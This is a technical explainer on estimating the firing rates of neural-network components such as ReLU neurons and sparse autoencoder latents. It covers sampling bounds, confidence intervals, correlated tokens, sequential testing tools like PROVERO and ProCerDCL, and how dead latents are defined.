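# Estimating how often a part of a neural network fires over an input distribution

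## What a firing rate is

A neural network is a function built from many simple numerical operations, and training sets the numbers (the weights) inside them. Researchers who want to understand a trained network usually study it in parts, and one of the first things they ask about a part is how often it is active. A part's firing rate is the fraction of inputs on which it is active, which might be one in two, one in a thousand, or one in a billion. The rate depends on what counts as active and on where the inputs come from. Even when both are specified, a small rate can be very hard to estimate.

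"Component" here covers any internal part whose activity one might measure. The simplest is a neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results to a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. One common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns the sum when it is positive and zero otherwise, so a ReLU neuron has a clean off state. (The inputs that switch on a first-layer ReLU neuron all lie on one side of a flat boundary; mathematicians call such a set a halfspace.)

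Neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, so much recent work instead measures the latents of a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that researchers train on the language model's activations, the vectors that pass between its layers. In the notation of *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025), the autoencoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of non-negative numbers, f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), then rebuilds x as W_dec f + b_dec. Researchers train it to rebuild x accurately with only a few non-zero entries in f. Each entry of f is a latent, and ideally each latent responds to one recognisable thing in the text. A latent that never fires is dead, and one that fires on a large share of inputs is dense.

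Circuits and rules are components too. A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that together carry out one computation. Its units can be latents. For example, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) builds "feature circuits" from the 425,984 latents of 26 autoencoders, one for each layer of a language model. A rule is a logical condition that describes when something fires, such as "features 3 and 7 are on and feature 12 is off". A neuron or latent has a numerical value that can be compared with a threshold, but someone has to define when a circuit is active, such as when its last unit is on or when all of its units are.

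### The definition

Fix a component and a condition of activity. Let g(x) equal 1 if the component meets the condition on input x, and 0 if it does not. Let D be the input distribution, the probability distribution from which inputs come. The firing rate is

p = Pr[g(x) = 1] = E[g(x)], with x drawn from D.

The probability equals the average E[g(x)] because g(x) is always 0 or 1, so its average is the fraction of the time it equals 1. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the same problem for a whole model, where the aim is to find the probability that the output has some yes/no property over a given input distribution. The same definition applies to an internal activation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, choose the probabilities instead of estimating them. They assign firing probabilities to 16,384 artificial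 features, draw a 0 or 1 for each, and add up the directions of the features that drew a 1 to make synthetic activations. Experimenters can then train an autoencoder on activations whose features fire at rates they control, which they can't do with a real language model.

People want to know p for different reasons. Some want to describe components. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for writing text that activates a chosen latent, sorts its latents into low, medium and high activation density. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) picks controls for its causal tests from latents with similar firing rates. Others want to find unused parts, since a dead latent is, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put it, wasted capacity. Another reason is safety, because a model can perform well on average and still do something highly undesirable on very rare inputs.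 Wu and Hilton point out that those inputs become much more likely when the distribution shifts, especially when an adversary chooses the shift. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) observes that heavy use of a model can also turn a low-probability event into a certainty.

### A unit whose rate is known exactly

Some components are small enough to solve by hand. One example is a ReLU neuron that takes 20 binary features as input, each on with probability 0.1, independently of the others. All its weights are 1 and its bias is −7. If k features are on, the weighted sum plus the bias is k − 7, so the neuron fires (has a positive output) exactly when k is at least 8. We call this neuron the 8-of-20 unit.

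An input with exactly k features on has probability 0.1^k × 0.9^(20−k), and there are C(20, k) such inputs, where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from 20. The firing rate is therefore a binomial sum:

p = Σ C(20, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(20−k), over k = 8, 9, …, 20.

| Features on | Number of such inputs | Probability of each | Contribution to p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 125,970 | 2.82 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0003558 |
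| 9 | 167,960 | 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0000527 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 3.49 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0000064 |
| 11 to 20 | 431,910 | smaller still | 0.0000007 |

The total is 0.0004156, or roughly one input in 2,400. About 86% of it comes from inputs that only just reach the threshold. Of the 1,048,576 possible inputs, 910,596 (87%) fire the unit, but together they carry only 0.04% of the probability, so a component's firing rate can be very different from the share of possible inputs that fire it.

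### Threshold, unit and distribution

Moving the threshold of the 8-of-20 unit by one changes its firing rate several-fold. The rate is 23.9 in 10,000 if the unit needs at least 7 features to fire, and 0.6 in 10,000 if it needs at least 9. The firing rates of real components also depend on the threshold, and practice varies. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso count a latent as firing when its value is above zero. Many language models use smoother functions than ReLU, such as GELU, which returns small negative numbers where ReLU returns zero. A neuron in those models has no clear off state, so whoever measures its firing rate has to choose a cut-off.

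Autoencoders often have a built-in cut-off. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) describes two common designs. A JumpReLU autoencoder sets to zero any latent below a fixed threshold. A top-k autoencoder keeps only the k largest latents on each token (the word or word fragment a language model reads as one unit) and sets the rest to zero. Under top-k, a latent's firing rate depends partly on the other latents, because a latent can be set to zero when others grow larger, even if its own value before the selection stays the same.

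Stricter cut-offs are also possible. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) finds topics in documents by counting latents rather than words, as older methods do. It counts a latent only where its activation exceeds the 80th percentile of that latent's non-zero activations. On the data used to set the percentile, this cuts every latent's rate to about a fifth of its above-zero rate, without any change to the model.

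A firing rate also depends on the unit counted. A language model processes text token by token, so the usual rate is a share of tokens, but for many purposes the natural unit is a document, or an image in a vision model. *Latent Terms* (2026), a paper on document search, sums each latent over all the tokens of a document and treats it as active in that document if the sum is above zero, so one firing is enough. Suppose a component fires on 4.2 tokens in 10,000 and documents are 1,000 tokens long. If tokens fire independently, the chance that a document contains at least one firing is 1 − (1 − p)^1000, or about 34%. If the firings come in runs of ten consecutive tokens, the document rate is only about 4% at the same token rate.

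Latents do fire in runs like these. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* studies how long latents stay on and finds that, for a typical latent, 5 to 11% of runs are separated from the next run by exactly one silent token, probably in part because a barely active latent briefly drops below the cut-off. Two runs separated this way can be counted as one episode or two. Converting a token rate into a document rate requires some knowledge of how the firings cluster.

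The input distribution can matter more than either, so a firing rate means little unless the distribution is stated. If the probability of each feature rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the firing rate of the same 8-of-20 unit rises from 0.04% to 3.2%, a factor of 77. If the inputs are uniform random bits, with each feature on half the time, the unit fires on 87% of them.

The input distribution is easy to specify for artificial features, but for text researchers have to use a substitute. Wu and Hilton use eight fully specified distributions, including random hexadecimal characters and random English words, and draw every token independently. Real text isn't like this, but the firing probability is well defined. More often, researchers use a large corpus, and the firing rate is then specific to that corpus. Sun and colleagues call a latent dense when it fires on more than 10% of tokens. They compute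 the frequencies for their own autoencoders over 100 million tokens of C4, a corpus of web text. For Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, they take the frequencies from an online database. A latent with a firing rate near 10% could be dense on one corpus but not on another.

### Active or used

So far, "fires" has meant that a number passes a threshold. Often the person asking wants something stronger, which is how often the network uses the component to produce its output. That is a causal question, and the standard approach is ablation, which means removing the component, running the network again, and seeing what changes. Let u(x) equal 1 if removing the component on input x changes the output by more than some tolerance, and 0 otherwise. The rate of use is E[u(x)], the same average as the firing rate but with u(x) in place of the threshold indicator.

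Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, describes how to measure the effect of a single latent. The latent's contribution to the activation vector is its value times its decoder direction. The experimenter subtracts this contribution at one token, lets the model finish its computation, and measures how much the predicted next-token probabilities change. A latent fires at many tokens, but most experimenters test it at the token where it fires most strongly. Noël trained six autoencoders from the same starting weights with small differences in training, so that corresponding latents could be compared. Between any two autoencoders, only about 14% of latents fired most strongly at the same token. An effect measured at a single token is weak evidence about the rate of use, which is an average over all tokens.

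A component can be active without affecting the output. Suppose a network contains the 8-of-20 unit and a second unit that fires when at least 5 of the same features are on, and the network outputs 1 if either fires. The second unit fires whenever the 8-of-20 unit does, so deleting the 8-of-20 unit doesn't change the output on any input. By this test, the 8-of-20 unit's rate of use is zero, even though its firing rate is still 4.2 in 10,000.

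Something similar happens in trained models. In one late layer of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues studied the 0.4% of latents that align most with directions the model's final output matrix shrinks almost to zero. Three quarters of these latents fire on more than a tenth of tokens. Ablating some of them changes the entropy of the model's predictions (how spread out the probabilities are) far more than ablating random latents does, while ablating others has a negligible effect. The latter may affect the output in ways this test didn't measure, but frequent firing did not indicate which latents mattered for entropy.

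Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, compare the two notions across many latents. They used autoencoders for one layer of the same model, ranging in size from about 16,000 latents to about a million. Over that range, the number of latents that fire on more than 1 token in 10,000 grew 15.6-fold, from 15,973 to 249,566. The number whose estimated effect on the output passed a fixed cut-off grew 4.35-fold, from 328 to 1,427. The difference in growth is suggestive, but the counts themselves are not reliable. The starting figure of 328 means little because the cut-off was chosen to select the top 2%. The effects are gradient-based estimates, which in the paper's own checks correlated only weakly (0.36) with the result of setting latents to zero.

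A latent's direction can also matter for inputs on which the latent does not fire. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, built a toy network in which some pairs of features point in opposite directions along a single line. A latent that fires for one feature in such a pair does not fire for the other, so ablating it on inputs that contain the other feature has no effect. Yet pushing the activations along the latent's direction, with the right sign, still controls that other feature.

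Testing every component on every input by ablation takes a lot of compute, and testing every combination of components is infeasible. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, train a predictor of which components the network needs on each input. Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents, each the product of one column and one row. For every subcomponent and input, a small auxiliary network outputs a causal importance between 0 and 1. Training multiplies each subcomponent by a random number drawn uniformly between its importance and 1, and penalises any change in the network's output. A subcomponent with importance 1 is therefore left unchanged, while one with importance 0 may be reduced by any amount. A further penalty pushes all the importances down, so a value should stay high only where the network needs the subcomponent. The method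 gave sensible results on toy models with a known structure. For example, in a network that represents five features in two dimensions, it found five subcomponents, one for each feature.

The successor paper, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), adds deliberately damaging multipliers to the random ones and scales the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 ended up with a mean importance above one in a million, and on average 205 had non-zero importance at a given token. The paper uses "active" in two senses, causal importance and subcomponent activation, which measures how strongly the incoming activations interact with a subcomponent. The two can differ because later parts of the network may suppress the effect of a strong interaction.

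Learned importance still requires an arbitrary cut-off, and the 2026 paper reports results for importance above 0, 0.1 and 0.5. Subcomponents with an importance of zero can also still matter. Cutting the supposedly unimportant subcomponents in the most damaging combination found by 20 steps of optimisation did moderate damage to the model's predictions, and the combination found by 160 steps ruined them.

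Redundancy is a deeper problem. In the earlier example of two units that back each other up, the network can lose either unit but not both when 8 or more features are on. Every combination of unimportant parts must be removable, so at least one of the two units has to count as important. The 2025 method doesn't favor either unit, since the total importance is the same. The 2026 method also applies a penalty per use that rises slightly the more often a subcomponent is used. In theory, this favors the 8-of-20 unit, whose rate of use would then be 4.2 in 10,000 instead of zero. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), which extends the 2025 method, concedes that ablations are "not truly causal" because the parts of a model interact. A rate of use depends on the test used, much as a firing rate depends on the threshold.

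### How wrong an estimate is

For a fixed component, condition and distribution, let p be the true rate and q an estimate of it. The additive error is |q − p|, and the relative error is |q − p| / p. If a latent fires on 30% of tokens, an estimate of 31% has an additive error of one percentage point and a relative error of about 3%, so the estimate is good by either measure.

Additive error is close to useless for a rate of one in a million. An estimate of zero has an additive error of 0.000001, and an estimate of one in ten thousand has one of 0.000099. Both are well within a tolerance of 0.001, as is an estimate of zero for the 8-of-20 unit. But on a system that handles a billion inputs a day, the true rate means 1,000 firings a day, while the first estimate implies none and the second implies 100,000. Relative error distinguishes the two estimates, at 100% for the first and 9,900% for the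 second.

The relative error of an underestimate can't exceed 100%, however low the estimate is, so for very small rates it is more useful to look at p/q, the ratio of the true rate to the estimate. Wu and Hilton grade their methods with the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is zero when the estimate is exact. The loss is about 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low, and it grows without limit as the estimate approaches zero. Squared error would barely distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. Penalizing low estimates more heavily suits a safety audit, where an underestimate can hide a real failure, though *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* notes that overestimates also cause problems, through false alarms and misdirected auditing effort.

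## Counting firings in a random sample

The most direct way to estimate a firing rate is to draw N inputs from the input distribution, run the network on each one, and count how many make the component fire. If K of them do, the estimate is q = K/N. This is called the Monte Carlo estimator. It requires no knowledge of the weights, and the number of inputs it needs depends only on the true rate p and the accuracy wanted. A bigger network needs more compute per run but not more runs. The method works poorly when p is small, because most runs then produce no firing and add little information about the rate.

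### How far the estimate strays

Each input contributes a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise. Since 0 and 1 are their own squares, E[g²] = E[g] = p, and the variance of one contribution is p − p² = p(1 − p). The variances of independent draws add, so K has variance Np(1 − p). Dividing K by N divides its variance by N²:

Var(q) = p(1 − p)/N.

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between q and p. When p is small, the standard error divided by p is about 1/√(Np), so it depends on the expected number of firings, Np, rather than on N alone. The 8-of-20 unit (rate 0.0004156) fires about four times in ten thousand inputs, which gives a standard error of 49% of the rate. In a million inputs it fires about 416 times, and the standard error falls to 4.9%. For a latent that fires on 30% of tokens, ten thousand independent tokens give a standard error of 1.5%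 of the rate.

### Sample sizes with a guarantee

A standard error describes a typical sample, and a guarantee has to limit the chance of an unusual one. For additive error, Hoeffding's inequality does this:

Pr(|q − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to a permitted failure probability δ and solving for N gives N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 18,400 inputs, whatever p is. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this formula to decide how many input histories to test for unwanted behaviour.

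For the 8-of-20 unit, an additive error of 0.01 is 24 times the firing rate. Reducing ε to a tenth of the rate raises Hoeffding's sample size to about 1.07 billion. Most of those samples are unnecessary, because the inequality allows for the largest possible variance, 1/4 at p = 1/2, and this unit's variance is about 600 times smaller.

Chernoff's bound takes the smaller variance into account. For a relative error ε of at most 1, it states that

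Pr(|q − p| ≥ εp) ≤ 2 exp(−ε²pN/3),

so N ≥ 3 ln(2/δ)/(ε²p) is enough. For 10% relative error at 95% confidence, the 8-of-20 unit needs about 2.7 million inputs. Multiplying the formula by p shows that the sample must contain about 1,100 expected firings at any rate, so a component that fires once in a million inputs needs 1.1 billion of them. The bound is somewhat loose. The normal approximation, which treats q as bell-shaped around p, suggests that 384 expected firings would do, or about 920,000 inputs for the 8-of-20 unit, but it comes without a guarantee.

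### Intervals from an observed count

The next step after sampling is to find the firing rates compatible with K firings. A method for computing 95% confidence intervals should give an interval that contains the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. The share of samples in which it actually does is the method's coverage.

The textbook 95% confidence interval, the Wald interval, is q ± 1.96√(q(1 − q)/N). Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated its coverage exactly and found it erratic. At a true rate of 0.005, coverage rises to 94.5% as the sample grows to 591, then drops to 79.2% at 592. It drops because an interval based on a single firing just reaches 0.005 at N = 591 but falls just short at N = 592. About 15% of samples of that size contain exactly one firing, and at N = 592 none of their intervals contain the true rate.

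For the 8-of-20 unit and 10,000 inputs, the Wald interval covers the true rate in about 91.5% of samples. It lies wholly below the true rate in 8.1% of samples and wholly above it in 0.4%. Most misses therefore underestimate the rate, which is the worse error in an audit of rare failures.

The Wilson interval also uses the normal approximation, but it calculates the standard error at each candidate rate instead of at q. It keeps every p for which q lies within 1.96 standard errors, and solving the resulting quadratic equation gives the limits

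[K + z²/2 ± z√(Nq(1 − q) + z²/4)] / (N + z²), with z = 1.96.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower limit is the rate at which K or more firings would have probability 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which K or fewer would have that probability. The interval contains the true rate with probability at least 95%, whatever that rate is.

| Firings observed | Wald, per 10,000 | Wilson, per 10,000 | Clopper-Pearson, per 10,000 |
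|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 10,000 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.84 | 0 to 3.69 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −0.96 to 2.96 | 0.18 to 5.66 | 0.03 to 5.57 |
| 4 in 10,000 | 0.08 to 7.92 | 1.56 to 10.28 | 1.09 to 10.24 |
| 416 in 1,000,000 | 3.76 to 4.56 | 3.78 to 4.58 | 3.77 to 4.58 |

With hundreds of firings, the choice of interval hardly matters. With a handful, the Wald interval can include negative rates or shrink to a point. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found the same faults in error bars for language-model test scores. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% Wald-type intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, and consider the normal approximation adequate for benchmarks with thousands of questions. Test scores are rarely close to zero, but a rare component may fire only once or twice in a sample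 of thousands, which is too few for the normal approximation.

Wilson intervals can miss the true rate too often when that rate is very low. After a single firing the lower limit is 0.1765/N, so if the true rate is just below that, only samples with no firings give an interval that contains it. Brown and colleagues put the coverage there at 83.8% for large N. Replacing the lower limit after one firing with 0.051/N, and making similar changes at counts of two and three, removes the worst drops in coverage. Brown and colleagues call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless strict coverage is essential. For rare components, strict coverage seems worth the extra width, especially since the upper limits in the table differ so little.

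### When nothing fires

A sample with no firings still limits the rate. A component with rate p stays silent through N independent inputs with probability (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is very close to 3/N because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Any rate above 3/N would have produced at least one firing with probability above 95%, so 3/N is an upper 95% bound. (The Clopper-Pearson limit in the table is higher, at 3.69/N, because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% error on each side.)

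Medical researchers use the same bound when no patient in a trial had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30, and warns that observing no cases of a side effect does not show that the drug never causes it. It also advises asking how thorough the detection methods were. The equivalent check in a network is whether a lower threshold would have revealed some activity.

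A component that fires on one in a million inputs has a 0.37 probability of never firing in a million independent inputs. For any small firing rate p, the probability of seeing no firings in 1/p inputs is about the same. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on checking compiled networks, gives the example of 100 draws at a rate of 1%. A 95% chance of seeing at least one firing requires about 3/p inputs, which is about 7,200 for the 8-of-20 unit and three million for the one-in-a-million component.

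### Tokens from the same document

The formulas so far assume independent inputs, but firings on text tend to cluster. A latent that responds to legal language may fire many times in a contract and never in a recipe, so a second token from the same contract adds less information than a token from a new document. Treating the two as equivalent is a common mistake that makes estimates look more precise than they are.

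Let ρ be the correlation between the firing indicators of two tokens from the same document, and suppose each document supplies m tokens. The number of firings in a document has variance mp(1 − p) from the individual tokens, plus m(m − 1)ρp(1 − p) from the pairs. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the document's average:

[p(1 − p)/m] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The second bracket is the factor by which correlation inflates the variance, and dividing the number of tokens by it gives the effective sample size. With m = 256 tokens per document and a correlation of ρ = 0.02, the factor is 1 + 255 × 0.02 = 6.1. Even this small correlation has a large effect because each token shares its document with 255 others. A million tokens from about 3,900 documents then give the same precision as about 164,000 independent tokens, and the true standard error is about 2.5 times what the simple formula gives.

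Adding tokens to a document helps less and less as the document gets longer. If ρ stays at 0.02, a document of 256 tokens is worth 42 independent tokens, a document of 1,024 is worth 48, and no document is worth more than 50, however long. In practice ρ probably falls with length, since distant tokens have less in common, but new documents are still a better use of compute than longer ones. There's no reason to discard tokens, because one run over a document gives the activations at all of them.

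Bowyer and colleagues give a formula that works for documents of unequal length and doesn't require ρ. It starts from the usual squared standard error and adds

(1/N²) × Σ (gᵢ − q)(gⱼ − q), over all ordered pairs of different tokens i and j from the same document.

When documents have equal lengths, this amounts to estimating the factor above from the data. The correction needs many documents. In their simulations with small samples, intervals based on it still contained the true value less often than stated. A rare component can have this problem even in a large corpus if only a few documents contain any firings.

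A sample with no firings gives no information about ρ, so the safe approach is to count documents. Suppose 3,906 independent documents of 256 tokens, about a million tokens in all, contain no firing. With 95% confidence, the share of documents in the distribution that contain a firing is below 3/3,906, or 7.7 in 10,000. The token rate is this share multiplied by the average fraction of tokens on which the component fires in those documents, which can be anything from 1/256 to 1. The upper bound on the token rate is therefore between 3 in a million, if the component fires on only one token in each of those documents, and 770 in a million, if it fires on every token in them.

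### Thousands of components at once

One pass over a sample measures every component in the network, so researchers often report thousands of rates together. A common mistake is to compute a separate 95% interval for each rate and treat all the intervals as correct. With 16,384 latents and coverage of exactly 95%, an average of about 820 intervals will not contain the true rate.

A joint guarantee follows from the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Allowing each latent a failure probability of 0.05/16,384, or about 3 in a million, keeps the chance of any failure below 5%. The latents don't have to be independent of one another, so the same inputs can serve for all of them. Hoeffding's sample size for an additive error of 0.01 becomes

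N ≥ ln(2 × 16,384/0.05)/(2 × 0.01²) ≈ 67,000,

compared with 18,400 for one latent. The cost grows only with the logarithm of the number of latents, and a million of them would need about 88,000 inputs. For 10% relative error on every latent at least as active as the 8-of-20 unit, the requirement rises from 2.7 million inputs to 9.7 million.

The joint guarantee also covers latents that someone picks out after seeing the results, such as the ten with the lowest counts. Separate intervals give no such guarantee, because choosing latents with extreme counts tends to pick those whose estimates are far off by chance.

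Latents that never fire in the sample need the same correction, which raises the upper bound on their firing rates from 3/N to a joint bound of 12.7/N. Suppose all 16,384 latents fire at a rate of one in a million. About 6,000 of them would not fire in a sample of a million independent tokens, and counting those as dead would wrongly classify 37% of the autoencoder's latents.

### Stopping after enough firings

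Chernoff's sample size contains p, the number the sample is meant to reveal. Someone who guesses p too high stops too early, and someone who guesses too low wastes runs. Dagum, Karp, Luby and Ross avoided this by fixing the number of firings in advance instead of the number of inputs. As *Inverse Sampling for Nonasymptotic Sequential Estimation of Bounded Variable Means* (2007) describes their stopping rule, the sampler draws inputs until the total number of firings reaches a target Υ, then reports Υ divided by the number of inputs drawn. The target depends only on the accuracy wanted:

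Υ = 1 + 4(e − 2)(1 + ε) ln(2/δ)/ε², where e ≈ 2.718.

For 10% relative error at 95% confidence, the sampler stops at 1,167 firings. That takes about 2.8 million inputs for the 8-of-20 unit, slightly more than Chernoff's bound requires when p is known. A component that fires on a tenth of inputs reaches 1,167 firings after about 11,700 inputs.

The 2007 paper claims that the original proof, which covers any variable between 0 and 1, has a significant gap. For variables that are only ever 0 or 1, as firing indicators are, *An unbiased estimate for the mean of a {0,1} random variable* (2013) presents a method with a simpler analysis. For each input, the sampler draws a waiting time from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and it adds up these times until the kth firing. If the total is T, then (k − 1)/T is an unbiased estimate of the firing probability p. Changing p only rescales T, so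 the relative error has the same distribution at every p.

*Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025), a review, gives an upper bound of 2 ln(2/δ)/[ε²p(1 − 4ε/3)] on the expected number of inputs for this method. For the 8-of-20 unit, the bound is about 2 million inputs. Since the distribution of the relative error is known, one can also calculate the smallest suitable k directly. About 390 firings, or roughly 940,000 inputs, are enough for 10% error at 95% confidence. The method therefore guarantees its accuracy with about as many inputs as the normal approximation needs.

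Neither procedure stops if the component never fires, so in practice the sampler needs a cap on the number of inputs. If the component has not fired by the cap, the result is only an upper bound of 3/N on its firing rate.

### Testing a rate against a threshold

People often only want to know whether a rate is below some limit, and checking this can take far fewer inputs than estimating the rate. With about 34,000 inputs, there is a 95% chance of establishing, with a 1% risk of error, that the 8-of-20 unit fires on fewer than one input in 1,000. Estimating its rate to within 10% by Chernoff's bound takes about 80 times as many inputs.

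*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) introduces PROVERO, a tool for questions of this kind. The user chooses a threshold θ, a margin η and an error probability δ. PROVERO should answer yes if p is at most θ and no if p exceeds θ + η, each with probability at least 1 − δ. If p is in between, either answer is acceptable. The paper applies PROVERO to how often a network misclassifies randomly altered copies of an image, but the procedure works for any yes/no property of an input, including whether a component fires.

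PROVERO's basic step takes two rates, θ₁ < θ₂, and draws

N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))²/(θ₂ − θ₁)² × ln(1/δ)

inputs to tell whether p is below the lower rate or above the higher one. Wide gaps are cheap to test, so PROVERO starts with the widest. If p turns out to be near the bottom of the gap between 0 and θ, the answer is yes. If p is near the top of the gap between θ + η and 1, the answer is no. When neither test is decisive, PROVERO halves both gaps towards the threshold and tries again, down to a width of η. Each step receives an equal share of δ, so the union bound covers the whole search.

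With θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, estimating p closely enough to compare it with the threshold θ takes over 55 million inputs. PROVERO takes 4,246 if p is 0.3. This advantage disappears when p is very close to the threshold. In the paper's experiments, PROVERO used 27 to 687 times fewer inputs than plain estimation.

The largest saving is little evidence about rare events, because it came from a test with θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001. The margin η is ten times the threshold θ, so PROVERO may return either answer for any rate between 1 and 11 in 10,000, which includes the rate of the 8-of-20 unit. Reducing the margin to a tenth of the threshold would make the final step, already the largest, about 2,500 times larger.

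Li and colleagues presented ProCerDCL, a direct successor to PROVERO, in October 2026. They use it to check whether a network still makes the same predictions after a compiler has rewritten it to run faster. ProCerDCL replaces PROVERO's series of gaps with a single test that recalculates a confidence interval as the draws come in. The test returns yes once the upper limit is at or below θ, and no once the lower limit is above θ + η. If it reaches a cap on draws first, it returns neither. Its guarantee is stricter than PROVERO's because either answer counts as an error when p lies inside the margin between θ and θ + η.

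An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing p at one fixed sample size. Recalculating it after every draw raises the chance that at least one interval misses, and someone who chooses when to stop based on the results may stop at one that does. To account for repeated checks, ProCerDCL can divide δ among all the planned checks and use Clopper-Pearson intervals, or it can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that have a probability of at least 1 − δ of all containing p.

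In matched searches on four combinations of network, dataset and compiler, PROVERO needed 3.6 to 4.2 times as many draws as ProCerDCL. Part of ProCerDCL's advantage comes from being allowed to give no verdict. PROVERO needed 2.3 to 2.5 times as many draws as versions of ProCerDCL that, like PROVERO, always had to give one, though those versions also used a series of gaps. Of 840 checks for disagreement on more than one input in 1,000, ProCerDCL accepted 817, rejected 4 and left 19 undecided.

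Rare events still require many draws, with the easiest groups of inputs averaging about 12,400 at a threshold of one in 1,000 and 128,800 at one in 10,000. Each search tests up to 22 to 32 perturbation sizes, so running each test at 99% confidence guarantees only 68 to 78% confidence for the search as a whole. Dividing the error allowance δ among the tests restores the 99% guarantee but requires about 50% more draws.

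### The same component on other inputs

All these guarantees apply only to the distribution that the inputs were drawn from. More samples bring q closer to the rate under that distribution, but not necessarily to the rate under another. One of the compiler faults that Li and colleagues studied changed the network's prediction on 0.52% of ordinary test images but about 6.5% of randomly perturbed ones. Another changed 17% of predictions across the neighbourhoods of 30 test images, but the rate in individual neighbourhoods ranged from 0 to 99%.

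Even a tiny shift in the input distribution can greatly change how often a rare component fires. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for any set of inputs, so a firing rate can differ between them by at most that distance. If a latent fires on 30% of tokens, a distance of 0.001 keeps its rate between 29.9% and 30.1%. For a component that fires once in a billion inputs, the same distance allows the rate to rise to about one in 1,000, a million-fold increase. A sample from the original distribution would almost certainly contain none of the inputs that cause this increase.

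*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses a learned classifier to decide which input histories belong in the sample, so the sampled distribution can differ from the true one. Its guarantee adds the sampling error (the distance between the estimate and the rate under the classifier's distribution) to the mismatch error (the distance between that rate and the true one). Testing more histories reduces only the sampling error. A researcher who samples web text in place of the prompts a model will later receive faces both errors too, usually without a way to bound the mismatch error.

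## Firing rates measured in sparse autoencoders

Researchers measure firing rates most routinely in sparse autoencoders. They usually summarize one autoencoder's rates in a density histogram, where "density" means a latent's firing rate. The horizontal axis shows the firing rate on a logarithmic scale, because rates within one autoencoder can range from almost 1 to less than one in a million. The height of each bar is the number of latents whose rates fall within that bar's range.

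*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) plots a histogram of firing rates for a top-k autoencoder with 4,096 latents and k = 32. These settings fix the mean firing rate at 32/4,096, or 0.78%, whatever the latents have learned, so only the shape of the histogram is informative. It has a long tail and no large group of latents near zero.

A density histogram is least reliable at its left end. The lowest nonzero rate measurable with N tokens is 1/N, and the bars just above it contain latents that fired two or three times, whose true rates could easily differ from the estimates by a factor of two. A logarithmic scale can't show a rate of zero, so researchers count latents that never fired separately, as dead.

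### Dead means silent on N inputs

No finite sample can show that a firing rate is exactly zero, so every working definition of "dead" specifies how many inputs a latent must stay silent on. The text-to-speech paper requires a million silent tokens. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) requires 5 million silent activation vectors, and *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) requires 10 million. By the 3/N bound, silence on 10 million independent inputs means a rate below about 3 in 10 million. The table gives the probability that a latent with a known rate would count as dead.

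| True firing rate | Silent on 100,000 inputs | Silent on 1 million | Silent on 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 37% | 0.005% | about 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The 8-of-20 unit fires about 42 times in 100,000 inputs, so it would not count as dead under any of these windows. With a window of 1,000 inputs, it would count as dead 66% of the time.

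Researchers often count firings over a window during training, to select dead latents for an auxiliary loss that pushes them back into use. The weights change over the window, so the count doesn't describe any single version of the autoencoder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the latents that counted as dead in some of their autoencoders still fired, but at intervals much longer than the window.

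### Why some autoencoders have so many dead latents

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained top-k autoencoders with identical settings on different models. They counted a latent as dead if it never fired on 100,000 held-out examples. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, a language model, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. Within ESM3, another protein model, the share ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the layer.

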